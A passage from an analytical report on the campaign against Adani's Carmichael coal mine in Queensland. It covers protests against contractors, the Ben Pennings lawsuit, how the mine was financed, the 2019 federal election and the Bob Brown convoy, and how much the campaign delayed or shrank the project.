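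Direct action could still make the work unpleasant and more expensive. The Fifth Estate reported that protesters locked themselves to the gates of two pipe companies in Townsville, Iplex and Vinidex, to make them withdraw their tenders. Market Forces still lists Vinidex as a pipe supplier to the project. Some contractors had to pay for security against office invasions and similar protests, according to Bravus Mining and Resources' *Anti-coal activist Ben Pennings agrees to court orders stopping him from engaging* (2025). A contractor that expects such costs can refuse the work or add them to its price.

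Adani claimed in court that the campaign had scared off every "tier-one" contractor, meaning the largest firms, and that weaker competition among the rest had raised its contract costs by at least 15%. It also said its security spending had risen from $1 million to $5 million. Adani was seeking damages when it gave these figures, which Crikey reported, and the case ended before they could be tested at trial. Some increase in costs is plausible, since BMD's insurance problems alone had left Adani carrying extra risk.

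Private ownership and a Queensland base do not fully explain which contractors stayed. Caterpillar, which supplied locomotives through a subsidiary, and the French multinational Sodexo, which ran hospitality and cleaning at the railway camps, were both large listed companies with reputations to protect. The kind of work may have mattered as much. Several of the firms that refused, including Aurecon, Cardno and Worley, mainly sold the expertise of their engineers, who could object or leave. Most of those that stayed supplied machinery, materials or labour. But the engineering firm Calibre led the detailed design of the railway, and another, BG&E, worked on a 122 km section of it.

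### Secondary boycott law and the 2019 threat

The campaign's opponents also wanted to use competition law against it. A secondary boycott is joint action to stop a third party from dealing with a target business. Australia's Competition and Consumer Act 2010 generally prohibits it when the purpose and likely effect are to cause the target substantial loss. For example, union members in a dispute with a builder may break this law if they blockade a concrete supplier so that it cannot serve the builder. Campaigners did something similar when they blocked a contractor's gates to make it drop Adani.

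These provisions exempt a boycott, however, if its dominant purpose is substantially related to protecting the environment or consumers and it is not industrial action. The exemption does not excuse trespass, threats or other unlawful conduct, and a company might still sue on other grounds.

On 1 November 2019, Prime Minister Scott Morrison told the Queensland Resources Council that his government was looking for ways to outlaw campaigns against businesses that served the resources industry. The obvious way was to narrow or abolish the environmental exemption. That would most clearly have exposed blockades to legal action. Asking a bank for a rule-out statement might still have been legal, because the bank could decide for itself whether to lend. Morrison's government lost office in May 2022 without removing the exemption.

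### Adani's lawsuit against Ben Pennings

In 2020 Adani and its railway company sued Pennings under existing law, initially for A$600 million, as Martinich reported in *Activist claims win in 'biggest' anti-protest lawsuit*. The companies accused him of intimidating contractors, inducing them to break contracts, conspiring to harm Adani's business and misusing confidential information. None of these claims depended on secondary boycott law.

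The dispute over information concerned a Galilee Blockade campaign called "Dob in Adani" ("dob in" is Australian slang for informing on someone). The campaign asked for tips about companies working with Adani "or even thinking about it". Adani argued that Galilee Blockade had used confidential information from these tips to choose its targets.

In June 2020, before the main case began, Adani secretly asked for an order to search Pennings' home for a confidential mine plan. Two Queensland courts refused, partly because Adani had not shown that Pennings had the information. The appeal court also noted that Adani had not tried to show that its security costs resulted from any leak. Crikey reported that private investigators working for Adani had followed Pennings' wife to work and Pennings himself as he walked a child to school.

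In September 2020, however, Adani won an injunction. Justice Martin ordered Pennings to take down online material and barred him from using the confidential information or the responses to the "Dob in" campaign. The judge's preliminary view, formed without a full trial, was that the evidence tended to show Pennings had committed the tort of intimidation, which involves using unlawful threats to make someone act to their own or another person's harm. Pennings stepped down as Galilee Blockade's spokesman. He offered to make the injunction permanent if Adani dropped its claim for damages, but Adani refused.

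The company's lawyers admitted in March 2021 that they did not know which confidential information Pennings had, if any. They proposed to give his lawyers more than 350 contracts but to show Pennings himself only 10, as examples. In June, Justice Brown ruled that Pennings should have access to the documents, with sensitive details such as prices removed, so that he could defend himself.

In December 2024 Justice Brown struck out large parts of Adani's claim but allowed the company to rewrite them. She also required its solicitor to swear that he had made the necessary investigations and was satisfied there was a reasonable case concerning Downer, according to QLS Proctor's *Action against protestor* (2025). But she did not find the lawsuit an abuse of process, and she refused to end it or lift the injunction. Adani stressed that the injunction remained, AAP reported in *Activist happy as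 claims struck out of Adani legal saga*.

The case ended in November 2025 without a trial. Pennings agreed to court orders that permanently forbid him to seek Adani's confidential information or ask others to obtain it. Adani dropped its claim for damages and agreed not to pursue him for its legal costs. Green Left's *Adani drops long-running case against anti-coal activist Ben Pennings* reports that Adani had already reduced the claim to A$6 million. Pennings said he could still take part in civil disobedience.

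Those terms were close to the offer that Adani had rejected five years earlier. The delay had some value to the company, because the injunction had restricted a prominent opponent while Adani finished building the mine. Pennings described a heavy toll on his health, and about 20,000 people had contributed A$1.2 million to his legal costs. Such a case could well frighten other organisers, especially those who could not raise that much. But the case did not stop employees from leaking to other groups, and Market Forces published new tip-offs about Adani's insurers and brokers in 2022.

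Because Adani settled, no court decided whether the protests had made Downer or any other contractor leave. Mick Crowe, chief operating officer of Adani's Australian company, still said that "a number of high-profile businesses walked away from us because of his campaign". In 2017 Adani had called the split with Downer "simply a change in management structure".

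## How Adani built the mine without outside project finance

By mid-2018 Adani had approval for a 60 Mtpa mine, but no lender had committed the money to build it, so Adani made the project small enough for the group to pay for. It then used its own companies, a guarantee from an Indian state bank and credit from the Queensland government to fill the remaining gaps.

### A smaller mine and a shorter railway

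Adani switched to the shorter, narrow-gauge railway in September 2018 and at the same time lowered the mine's target from 60 to 27.5 million tonnes a year. Two months later, it said that output would start well below that and build up over time. Firstpost put the starting rate at around 10 million tonnes a year.

Central Queensland's existing coal lines are narrow gauge, so a standard-gauge railway would have needed its own track all the way to the coast. After Adani changed to narrow gauge, its line only had to reach the nearest track of the rail company Aurizon. This made Adani dependent on Aurizon, because the alternative was to build the rest of the railway itself. But Queensland's competition regulator oversees access to Aurizon's coal lines, so Aurizon had less freedom than a bank to turn a customer away.

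The smaller mine also needed no new port. Adani's terminal can load 50 million tonnes a year, and in its busiest year, 2024–25, it handled 35 million tonnes, including Carmichael's coal. At 60 million tonnes a year, the mine alone would have exceeded the terminal's capacity.

Mining Magazine reported an initial investment of about A$2 billion (US$1.5 billion) for a mine producing 10 to 15 Mtpa. Firstpost compared this with an earlier plan to spend A$16.5 billion and produce up to 40 Mtpa. On these figures, Adani cut the cost by about seven eighths and the starting output by up to three quarters. The comparison somewhat overstates the saving, since expanding to 27.5 Mtpa would have required further spending.

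Adani's final spending is much less clear. In November 2018 Adani said it had invested A$3.3 billion in its Australian businesses, but that figure included the port. The port's lease alone had cost A$1.829 billion in 2011, according to the terminal's general manager (Smith, 2025, *Statement in response to declaration request*). The A$2 billion figure is therefore best treated as an estimate made before construction.

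Environmental Law Australia attributes the redesign to the project's poor outlook, a lack of finance and the wish to save money. Adani kept the option of a bigger mine by designing the railway to carry 40 Mtpa, far more than the first stage needed. Tim Buckley of IEEFA warned that a 10 Mtpa mine could open the way to 300 Mtpa from the Galilee Basin. Fortune (2018) reported that Buckley also thought Adani might be building a stranded asset.

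### Where the group's money came from

The reduced project was a fairly small investment for the Adani group. By July 2021 the group's six listed companies had a combined market value of US$89 billion, according to Euromoney's *Banks hit by ‘fraud’ complaint to SEC over Adani SLB coal links*. Jugeshinder Singh, the group's chief financial officer, said commercial mining made up less than 5% of its capital spending. An analyst quoted by Fortune noted that miners with strong enough balance sheets often paid for projects themselves.

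The mine belongs to Bravus, which is wholly owned by a listed company, Adani Enterprises. Investors who would never lend to Carmichael may still buy the parent company's shares or bonds, because they expect to earn their return from its airports and other businesses.

A parent company's bondholders can help pay for a mine even if none of their money is spent there. Suppose the company has A$1 billion in cash and wants to build an airport and a mine, each costing A$1 billion. No bank will fund the mine, so the company sells A$1 billion of bonds to pay for the airport and spends its cash on the mine. All the bondholders' money goes into the airport, as promised, but without it the company could have built only one of the two.

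Banks that had refused to finance Carmichael kept working for other Adani companies after the ports company's 2020 bond issue. In July 2021 Adani Electricity Mumbai sold a US$300 million bond. The ten lead managers included Barclays, Citigroup, Deutsche Bank, JPMorgan and Standard Chartered. Investors placed orders worth nine times the amount on offer. Later that month 11 large banks managed a US$750 million bond sale for Adani's ports company.

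The ports company had sold Bowen Rail, the haulage firm that serves the mine, to Adani Enterprises in March. Some banks and investors had begun to avoid the ports company's bonds, and Euromoney mentions the company's ownership of Bowen Rail in that context. The sale removed one objection before the company next went to the bond market, though that may not have been the reason for it.

The Mumbai bond was sustainability-linked, which means the borrower pays more interest if it misses environmental targets but can spend the money as it likes. In September 2021 the Anthropocene Fixed Income Institute, a small Stockholm group that campaigns on climate in the bond market, complained about the bond to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The institute alleged that the issuer and the banks had committed fraud by not telling investors about the link to Carmichael. An outside review of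 the bond had also wrongly stated that the issuer had no involvement in coal. The reviewer corrected this six days after the banks had priced the bond, and its owner, Moody's, blamed an administrative error.

The complaint was about disclosure and did not trace any of the US$300 million to the mine. Singh replied that the two businesses were unrelated apart from a common shareholder, and that the group's listed companies did not lend to each other. The Mumbai company's ownership gives his reply some support. The Qatar Investment Authority owned about a quarter of the company, so passing the bond money to Carmichael would have meant using an outside shareholder's money for Adani's mine.

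Singh was less convincing when he said "There is no such thing as Adani Group", since the name appears 48 times in the bond's own offering document. Money also moved between Adani companies in Australia, where the coal port borrowed A$270 million from another Adani entity in 2020. The SEC had contacted neither side by the end of September 2021.

### The State Bank of India's guarantee

BankTrack's *Indigenous Australians to investors* (August 2022) counted 55 banks that had dropped direct finance for the mine, and argued that indirect investment was sustaining it. By then the project also had direct finance from outside the Adani group, in the form of a US$300 million guarantee from the State Bank of India, which had hesitated for years over a US$1 billion loan.

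The arrangement attracted attention after Hindenburg Research, an American short seller that profits when share prices fall, accused the Adani group of fraud and stock manipulation in January 2023. The group denied it, but its share prices collapsed. On 10 February, stock exchange filings showed that the bank's trustee had received more shares in three Adani companies as collateral. The bank said the shares backed a letter of credit for Carmichael, according to The Hindu's *Adani group firms pledge additional shares for key lender* (2023).

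A standby letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay a third party if its customer does not. The customer can then borrow from a lender that trusts the bank more than it trusts the project. The State Bank of India required collateral worth 140% of its exposure, or US$420 million on the full amount, and checked the collateral's value every month. The Free Press Journal's *Adani Ports, Transmission and Green Energy pledge shares to SBI* reported that the bank described the pledged shares as security "over and above the project assets".

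The guarantee was outside support given specifically for Carmichael, and it equalled a fifth of the announced construction cost. It was not project finance in the strict sense, because if the mine failed the bank could also sell shares in Adani's ports, power lines and solar farms. It is therefore accurate to say that Adani built the mine without outside project finance, but not that the mine received no direct outside finance. It is unclear whether the guarantee supported construction or replaced money the group had already spent. It was in place by June 2022, when Adani first had to add collateral, but that was six months after the first shipment.

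The disclosure troubled investors in Adani Green, the group's renewable energy company. KLP, Norway's largest pension fund, had sold its shares in the company on 30 January because it feared that money meant for clean energy could end up in coal, according to *ESG markets shudder as Adani Group credit arrangements suggest inadvertent financing* (Ritchie, 2023). More than 500 European funds that promoted environmental or social goals held Adani shares, directly or indirectly.

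These investors supported the mine indirectly. If their buying raised Adani Green's share price, the bank's collateral gained value, which lowered the bank's risk and in theory let it charge Carmichael less interest. Ulf Erlandsson, who runs the Anthropocene Fixed Income Institute, called this effect on the interest rate hypothetical. He also accepted that one shareholder's pledge does not necessarily implicate the others. TotalEnergies, which owned about a fifth of Adani Green, said its own shares had not been pledged.

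### The coal port and its lenders

The port had outside debt throughout. It was a safer borrower than the mine because eight large customers had long-term take-or-pay contracts with it, and about 60% of its capacity was for coal used in steelmaking. Its lenders could expect repayment even if Carmichael failed.

They became reluctant anyway. In March 2020 the port tried to sell a bond to replace debts about to fall due, but found too few buyers. The big international banks took no part in the sale, according to IFR's *Private credit rescues Adani’s NQXT*. The rating agency Fitch cut the port's debt to BB+, just below investment grade. The port used the A$270 million loan from another Adani company to repay the debt due that year.

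Accounts differ on where the port got the money to repay US$140 million that fell due in 2021. Market Forces wrote in *Adani repays massive coal port debt out of own pocket* (2022) that the port had probably found private lenders in the United States, whereas Euromoney reported that the Adani group had supplied the money. Euromoney's version is more likely, because another rating agency, S&P, wrote in May 2021 that the port had failed to refinance several debts due in 2020 and 2021 and had turned to its parent. In December 2022 the Adani family and group also repaid US$500 million of the port's bonds. Market Forces had contacted bondholders beforehand, and several replied that they had sold or would not invest again.

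After that the port turned to private credit funds, which lend directly to companies. In April 2024 two American firms, Farallon and King Street, lent it A$450 million for seven years at 9.5% interest. The port took a second private loan in early 2025, a month after S&P lowered its outlook for the port to negative over delays in refinancing, according to Outlook Business' *Adani’s Australian Port Secures Loan For Refinancing After Credit Risk Warning*. Mining Weekly's *Adani signs A$330m private loan for Australia coal port* (2025) named the lenders as King Street and Sona, a British firm.

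| Debt due | Amount | How the port repaid it |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | A$270 million | A loan from another Adani company |
| September 2021 | US$140 million | Probably the Adani group |
| December 2022 | US$500 million | The Adani family and group |
| June 2025 | A$329 million | A six-year private loan |

The port could afford the new loans. If the second loan carried the same interest rate as the first, as the port intended, the interest on the two would be about A$74 million a year. Adani Ports' *APSEZ acquires 50 MTPA capacity NQXT Australia* (2025) estimated the port's earnings before interest, tax and depreciation at A$228 million for the year to March 2025.

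It is hard to tell how much of the 9.5% was a penalty for the connection to Carmichael. Engineering News' *Adani's Aussie coal port gets A$500m private credit loan* reported that other Australian coal companies were also turning to expensive private loans as banks withdrew. Whitehaven Coal had offered lenders 6 to 6.5 percentage points above the benchmark rate on part of a recent loan, and IFR thought the port's rate looked cheap given its history. Adani had a further problem by the time of the second loan, because US prosecutors had indicted its chairman, Gautam Adani, in November 2024 over an alleged bribery scheme.

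In April 2025 Adani Ports, the listed company that had sold Bowen Rail four years earlier, agreed to buy the port from a related company in Singapore, in a deal that valued the business at A$3.975 billion including debt. The seller would receive new shares amounting to 6.24% of Adani Ports instead of cash, according to Adani Ports' *Intimation of outcome of board meeting held on April 17, 2025* (2025). Adani Ports (2025) announced that the deal closed that December, after a majority of the minority shareholders had approved it. Investors in Adani Ports' shares or bonds now have an interest in the terminal that exports Carmichael's coal.

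### Trains, royalties and a buyer for the coal

Adani came to own nearly everything that moves coal from the mine to the ship. It bought the port's operating company from the mining group Glencore in 2016, and Smith lists the railway and Bowen Rail among Adani's Queensland businesses. Bowen Rail hauls coal only for Carmichael. The main exception is Aurizon's track. Adani still hires a contractor for much of the digging. In 2025 it gave MacKellar a five-year contract worth about A$2 billion, according to Mackay and Whitsunday Life's *Bravus Secures $2 Billion Contract And Expansion At Carmichael Mine* (2025). Galilee Blockade had valued Downer's planned work at about the same amount.

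Queensland also in effect lent Adani money by agreeing on 1 October 2020 to let it postpone some of the royalties that coal miners pay the state. Such agreements leave a miner with more cash in a project's first years, but it must repay the postponed royalties later with interest, The Border Mail explained. The state's policy also required the miner to provide security, according to the Queensland Government's *Target date for Adani Royalties Deferral and Repayment Agreement extended* (2019). In 2018 Adani had promised to deliver the project "without requiring a cent of Australian taxpayer dollars".

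Neither side has disclosed the amount. The Australia Institute's *Queenslanders to lend Adani $271 million in royalty deal* based its estimate on a press report that Adani's royalties would be capped at A$5 million for five years. The figure depended on the mine plan, coal prices and exchange rates of the time, so the real sum could be quite different.

The arrangement ended up in court in 2023, when the Labor government sued Adani over unpaid royalties, but its conservative successor dropped the case in August 2025, according to The Point's *What did Adani get for the money it gave*, an opinion article from The Australia Institute. The new government agreed to honour the 2020 deal, and Bravus committed A$50 million to expanding the mine. The article questioned why a state would give up potential revenue in return for a company's promise to spend money on its own business. The treasurer,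 David Janetzki, had already said that Bravus would repay "every cent", with interest, and that there would be no more deferrals (Queensland Government).

Bravus (2025) says it has paid all the royalties it owes on its exports. That could be true even if it still has a large deferred sum to pay, because royalties the state has agreed to defer are not yet due. A deferral can be worth a lot to a miner. Argus Media's *Bravus to expand Australia’s Carmichael coal mine* (2025) reports that another Queensland coal company, Bowen Coking Coal, went into administration in July 2025 after the state refused it one.

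Adani also planned to do without outside buyers in the early years, saying in 2018 that the group would use all the coal itself. By October 2021 the plan had changed. Singh said most of the coal would go to the group's power station at Mundra, on India's west coast, because rail freight made it too expensive for the inland plants. The group would sell the other 3 to 5 million tonnes a year, or 30% to 50% of a 10 Mtpa output, to outside buyers.

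### Output and earnings since 2021

After the first shipment in December 2021, Bravus took about three years to raise output above 10 Mtpa. The mine produced 12.9 million tonnes in the year to March 2025, according to Argus Media, more than its stated capacity but only about a fifth of the 60 Mtpa that Adani first planned. Argus Media's *Adani raises coal output at Australia’s Carmichael mine* (2026) reported that production and sales were higher in April to June 2026 than a year earlier.

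Bravus now plans to reach 16 million tonnes a year by about 2029. The A$50 million it promised Queensland is the first part of an expansion of about A$500 million, which the state expects to create 600 jobs (Queensland Government's *Investment boost for Central Queensland’s resources sector* (2025)).

The mine opened at a very good time for its owner, as thermal coal prices reached record highs in 2022 after Russia invaded Ukraine. At an output of 10 Mtpa, each extra US$50 per tonne would bring in US$500 million a year, a third of the announced construction cost. Carmichael earned less than this from the surge because it was still building up production, and Queensland introduced higher royalty rates for expensive coal the same year. Higher prices on sales to the group's Mundra power station would have left the group no better off, because they would have raised the station's costs along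 with the mine's profit.

The group's overall results are a poor guide to the mine's profits. In April to June 2026 Adani Enterprises reported record earnings before interest, tax and depreciation of Rs 56.4 billion, up 49% on the year before, which it credited mainly to its airports, copper and renewable energy businesses (ANI's *Adani Enterprises Q1 EBITDA Jumps 49% to Record Rs 5,642 Crore* (2026)). After a large settlement with the US sanctions office, it made a net loss attributable to shareholders of Rs 11.6 billion for the quarter.

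Investors were still willing to fund Adani. In July 2026 Adani Enterprises, which owns Carmichael, raised Rs 150 billion, roughly US$1.6 billion, by selling new shares to large institutions. IANS's *Adani Enterprises clocks highest-ever quarterly EBITDA at Rs 5,642 crore* (2026) quotes Gautam Adani calling the sale a sign of "strong institutional confidence". Bids came to 3.8 times the base size of the offer. The sale came too late to have funded the mine, but it raised about as much as the first stage was expected to cost. The group's most serious known difficulty raising money came in early 2023, when it called off a share sale after Hindenburg's allegations about its accounts and share dealings, which had little to do with coal.

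## The 2019 election and government approvals

After Adani announced in November 2018 that it would fund the mine itself, it depended much less on banks, but it still needed ministers and officials to sign its last approvals. A government could stop the project by refusing a permit, however much money Adani had, whereas a company that refused to work on the mine couldn't stop another from taking the job.

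Ministers also had to please different people than Westpac, which had customers all over Australia. A party trying to win an election has to think hardest about the seats that might change hands, and some of those were in coal country. Queensland's Labor government had already used its powers both for and against Adani. It vetoed the federal railway loan in 2017, but according to Environmental Law Australia, the state had changed its water law about a year earlier to spare Carmichael a further round of public objections to its water licence.

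### The approvals still outstanding in early 2019

Adani had held the main approvals since April 2016: the federal environmental approval, a state environmental authority and the mining lease. It still needed approval for its plans to manage the mine's effects on groundwater and the black-throated finch before it could start major work.

| Plan | Who had to approve it | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Groundwater, including the Doongmabulla Springs | Federal environment minister | Approved in April 2019, days before the election was called |
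| Groundwater, including the Doongmabulla Springs | Queensland's environment department | Approved on 13 June 2019 |
| Black-throated finch | Queensland's environment department | Rejected in early May 2019; approved on 31 May |

Under the finch plan, Adani would clear the land gradually so that the birds moved elsewhere. Some ecologists objected that the plan would let cattle graze on land set aside for the finches. The state environment department had commissioned an expert report on the mine's effects on the bird, and the Australian Conservation Foundation asked to see it. The department missed the legal deadline to respond, and Adani opposed the report's release. The state's information commissioner ruled in the foundation's favour in December 2019, six months after Queensland approved the plan.

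The last decisions fell to a state Labor government while the federal Labor Party, then in opposition, was campaigning in a national election. Federal Labor said it would support the mine only if Adani obtained its environmental approvals, and it doubted that the mine was viable. According to Muller's parliamentary research paper *The 2019 federal election* (2020), a large union threatened to campaign against Labor candidates if the party seemed unlikely to let the mine proceed.

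### Bob Brown's convoy

Bob Brown, a former leader of the Australian Greens, set off from Tasmania with a convoy of vehicles on 17 April 2019, six days after Prime Minister Scott Morrison called the election for 18 May. He wanted to show politicians that Australians opposed the mine. More vehicles joined in Victoria and New South Wales, and the convoy reached Brisbane on 22 April before continuing to central Queensland. It ended at Parliament House in Canberra.

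*Environmental Activism and Political Outcomes* (Do and Maitra, 2025) reports that supporters of the mine threw stones at the convoy and shouted abuse in Clermont, a town in the coal region. Many people in the region depended on coal for their living. The people of Clermont heard visitors from the south opposing a mine that locals hoped would provide work. They had nothing to concede that was comparable to a bank turning down a loan to satisfy protesters.

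The convoy also helped the governing Liberal-National Coalition, which could keep repeating its unreserved support for the mine while Labor had a more complicated position to defend. In *Review of Labor's 2019 Federal Election Campaign*, the party's inquiry into its defeat, Emerson and Weatherill thought Labor's position reasonable but hard to sustain in such an emotional debate. Labor had governed with the Greens' support after the 2010 election, which made it easier for the Coalition to claim that the two parties agreed about Adani.

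R. M. Colvin, a social scientist at the Australian National University, studied media coverage of the convoy to see how people came to regard one another as "us" and "them". In *Our social identity shapes how we feel about the Adani mine*, Colvin (2020) concluded that the media, helped by politicians, had built a story of inner-city "greenies" against Queensland mining communities. This explains how a protest against one company could look like an attack on a whole region. Colvin analysed news coverage, not voting, so the study can't show how many people changed their votes.

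### The vote in the coal seats, and the final approvals

Labor had led the opinion polls for almost the whole parliamentary term, but the Coalition won 77 of the 151 seats in the House of Representatives to Labor's 68. Australians rank the candidates on their ballot, and analysts use those rankings to calculate a two-party vote between Labor and the Coalition. The Coalition won 51.5% of this vote nationally, up 1.2 percentage points from 2016. In Queensland its share rose 4.3 points, and Labor won only six of the state's 30 seats.

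Labor's inquiry named seven seats where coal communities had contributed to heavy losses of votes. The swings below are rounded from the final count.

| Seat | Region | Two-party swing against Labor (points) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capricornia | Central Queensland | 12 | Coalition held |
| Dawson | Mackay and the coast to its north | 11 | Coalition held |
| Flynn | Gladstone and its hinterland | 8 | Coalition held |
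| Herbert | Townsville | 8 | Coalition gained from Labor |
| Hunter | Hunter Valley, New South Wales | 9 | Labor held |
| Paterson | Hunter region, New South Wales | 6 | Labor held |
| Shortland | Hunter region, New South Wales | 5 | Labor held |

On election night, Michelle Landry, the Coalition member for Capricornia, thanked the convoy for helping her achieve a swing that then stood at 10.5 points.

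Within days of the election, Queensland's Labor premier, Annastacia Palaszczuk, said publicly that she was fed up with the delays, and she got the Coordinator-General to arrange deadlines for the two remaining decisions. The state environment department approved the finch plan 13 days after the election and the groundwater plan 13 days after that, and construction then began.

The department might well have approved both plans eventually, since Adani had revised them several times. But the election almost certainly hastened the decisions. The premier had to face voters in 2020, and after losing badly in central Queensland, Labor had good reason not to delay the mine further. Opponents won a court case over a water scheme that same June, but this did not stop construction.

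### Did the campaign cost Labor the election?

Emerson and Weatherill agreed that the mine had hurt Labor in coal country. They wrote that the party's ambiguity about Adani and some anti-coal rhetoric had "devastated its support" in the mining communities of regional Queensland and the Hunter Valley, and that the convoy had made this worse. But they attributed the national defeat to a weak strategy, a failure to adapt when Morrison replaced Malcolm Turnbull as prime minister, and an unpopular leader. They added that Adani did not explain the large swings in most of south-east Queensland, though a belief that Labor opposed mining may have lost it some votes there too.

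Labor won 68 of the 76 seats it needed for a majority. Winning all four of the Queensland coal seats would have given it 72 seats to the Coalition's 73, with six held by others. Most commentators had expected Labor to win by taking seats in Victoria and New South Wales, and had not expected it to gain any in Queensland. Coal can explain why Labor lost Herbert and came nowhere near winning the other three coal seats, but not why it failed to make the expected gains elsewhere.

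#### What happened along the convoy's route

Do and Maitra tried to measure the convoy's own effect. They divided the eastern states into 1,536 areas with about 11,000 residents each and compared how much the Coalition's two-party vote rose between 2016 and 2019 in areas on and off the route. The rise was about 2.5 points larger in areas the convoy drove through, and 2.5 to 3.3 points larger where it stopped. Queensland accounted for nearly all of this difference. The Coalition gained about 4 points there in areas off the route and 9 points in those on it. By the 2022 election the extra gain was no longer detectable.

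The paper's abstract gives a larger figure, a Coalition vote 10% higher along the route. The 10% is a percentage of the Coalition's vote, not percentage points, and it includes a gap between areas on and off the route that already existed in 2016.

The convoy's effect is hard to separate from that of coal mining, since Brown deliberately drove into mining country. When Do and Maitra allowed the swing to depend on the share of residents who worked in mining, the convoy's effect fell to between 0.6 and 1.7 points, too little to distinguish from chance. But when they compared these areas with others that had similar past voting and mining employment, the effect was again 2.6 points along the route and 3.3 points at the stops. The convoy probably cost Labor some votes in central Queensland, but miners there might have turned against the party almost as strongly without it.

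Results in the Hunter Valley suggest the same. Do and Maitra found no extra gain for the Coalition along the route in New South Wales, yet Labor lost a great deal of support in the Hunter's coal seats. Labor's position on coal seems to have mattered more there than the sight of protesters driving past.

Even the larger estimates are too small to account for the national result. The convoy's route passed through 142 of the 1,536 areas, about 9%. An extra 2.5 points in those areas amounts to roughly 0.2 points across the eastern states, and Labor fell 1.5 points short of half the national two-party vote. This calculation leaves out voters who only saw the convoy on television, because they lived both on and off the route.

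Labor's private polling also suggests that the party's support fell before the convoy reached Queensland. In the marginal seats tracked, its two-party vote dropped from 51% to 47% in the first week of the campaign and was 50% on the night before the election. The polling turned out to be inaccurate, so it is only weak evidence about the timing.

#### Tax, leadership and Clive Palmer

The Australian Election Study, a survey of 2,179 voters, suggests that the economy influenced the result more than coal did. In *The 2019 Australian Federal Election*, Cameron and McAllister (2019) reported that 43% of voters chose an economic issue as the most important, while 21% chose the environment or global warming, the highest share on record. More voters switched from Labor to the Coalition over the economy than switched the other way over the environment. Cameron and McAllister (2020) later concluded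 from the survey that voters' views of the parties' competence and leaders best explained the result.

Their report named the convoy as one of two factors behind the swing in Queensland, along with votes for minor parties that flowed to the Coalition through preferences. But it cites no survey question about the convoy, so this was their interpretation of the state's result.

Labor had proposed to limit tax deductions for property investors and to end cash refunds of tax on company dividends. Cameron and McAllister called these policies a major factor in Labor's defeat and noted that 57% of people who owned an investment property voted Liberal. That comparison is weak evidence, because property investors tend to be better off and many would have voted Liberal anyway. Emerson and Weatherill disagreed with Cameron and McAllister, finding that the voters most affected by the dividend change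 had swung to Labor. They blamed more than A$100 billion of spending promises, which they said made poorer voters fear for the economy and their jobs.

Labor's analysts compared small areas, not individual voters. Poll Bludger's *Autopsy turvy* (2019) warned that this invites the ecological fallacy, the mistake of assuming that what is true of an area is true of the people in it. For example, an area with many retired shareholders might swing to Labor because of its younger residents. Claims about how miners voted need the same caution.

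In the election study, Labor's leader, Bill Shorten, was the least popular major-party leader since 1990. Clive Palmer, a mining businessman, made this worse. Palmer's United Australia Party spent an estimated A$60 million on advertising, according to Muller, or A$70 million, according to Labor's inquiry. In the last six weeks it spent more than Labor and the Liberals combined, and towards the end it aimed its attacks at Shorten. The party won 3.4% of the vote and no seats, but its preferences favoured the Coalition by about two to one.

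Preferences mattered in Queensland because One Nation, a right-wing populist party, won almost 9% of the vote there. In 2016 it recommended that its supporters in Herbert rank Labor above the Coalition, and Labor won the seat. In 2019 it recommended the Coalition in almost every marginal seat. Emerson and Weatherill thought Labor probably lost two seats because of this, Longman in Queensland and Braddon in Tasmania, but doubted that it had decided the coal seats.

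The claim that Stop Adani caused Labor's defeat is therefore much too strong. Labor lost many votes in coal regions because of the dispute over the mine, and may have lost the seat of Herbert because of it. Its climate policy also won it votes in the cities, but not enough in the seats it needed.

### The campaigners' reply

Brown called the idea that the convoy had won the election for the Coalition "hogwash". Richard Di Natale, then the Greens leader, accepted that the convoy had harmed Labor but blamed Labor for refusing to take a clear position on the mine.

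Labor's inquiry partly agreed with Di Natale, since it also criticised the party's ambiguity. A clear position may not have helped, though. Opposing the mine outright could have lost Labor even more votes in Capricornia and the Hunter. Supporting it would have pleased voters there but risked the votes that climate policy was winning in the cities.

Do and Maitra also found no consistent gain for the Greens along the convoy's route, in either house of parliament. Brown's reply concerns the election, but the convoy harmed the campaign more immediately by helping to make Adani a test of loyalty to regional Queensland just before the state government had to decide on the last permits.

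### Opinion in the cities and in coal country

The Australia Institute, which had opposed a federal loan for the mine, found in its polling that 44% of respondents opposed Carmichael and 30% supported it. Of all respondents, 23% were strongly opposed and 8% strongly in favour. A think tank that campaigns on an issue can choose questions that suit it, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

Labor's inquiry described the mine as popular in regional Queensland seats but not in inner-city ones. The voting fits this, as Queensland as a whole swung sharply against Labor while the inner Brisbane seats of Brisbane, Griffith and Ryan swung slightly towards it. Labor's seat polls during the campaign also showed it struggling in regional Queensland in particular.

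The election study's published questions did not cover the mine, but one covered how serious a threat voters thought global warming would pose to them in their lifetime. In Queensland 59% called it very or fairly serious, the lowest share of any state or territory, compared with 70% in Victoria. Many people in the coal region could accept that the climate was warming and still want the mine's jobs.

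A bank with branches across the country had little reason to follow opinion in Clermont. In 88% of the areas that Do and Maitra studied, fewer than one resident in a hundred worked in mining, although in a few areas more than one in ten did. Young people cared most about the environment, which half of voters aged 18 to 24 named as their main concern. Banks and engineering consultancies wanted these people as new customers and graduate recruits. Westpac could turn down the mine and lose some business in central Queensland, where only a small share of its customers lived.

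A political party can't average its support across electorates, because extra votes in inner Melbourne do not help it win Capricornia. Contractors based in the region faced the same local opinion as its members of parliament.

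## How much the campaign changed

Market Forces credits the campaign with delaying the Carmichael mine by around eight years and cutting it to one sixth of its planned size. The pressure may also have discouraged other companies from mining in the Galilee Basin and led banks and insurers to adopt policies against coal in general. The evidence is strongest for the reduction in the mine's size, but even there it supports only part of the campaigners' claim.

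### The eight-year delay

Adani shipped its first coal in December 2021, so a delay of eight years would mean it could otherwise have started shipping around the end of 2013. Neither the Queensland government nor the federal government had approved the mine by then.

| Period | Length | What Adani still lacked |
|---|---|---|
| October 2010 to July 2014 | 3 years 9 months | The main state and federal environmental approvals |
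| July 2014 to April 2016 | 1 year 9 months | A mining lease and, for ten weeks, a valid federal approval |
| April 2016 to November 2018 | 2 years 7 months | Money |
| November 2018 to June 2019 | 7 months | The last environmental plans |
| June 2019 to December 2021 | 2 years 6 months | A finished mine and railway |

If Adani had begun building in July 2014 and worked as fast as it later did, it would have shipped coal in early 2017. That leaves about five years of delay to explain, or less if a full-size mine would have taken longer to build.

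Campaigners' pressure on lenders can account for only part of those five years. Adani had no mining lease until April 2016, and low coal prices gave it little reason to hurry. In February 2016 Renew Economy, citing a report by Indian brokers, wrote that Adani had put the mine on hold until prices recovered. If Adani was waiting for better prices, a bank's refusal to lend would have added little delay.

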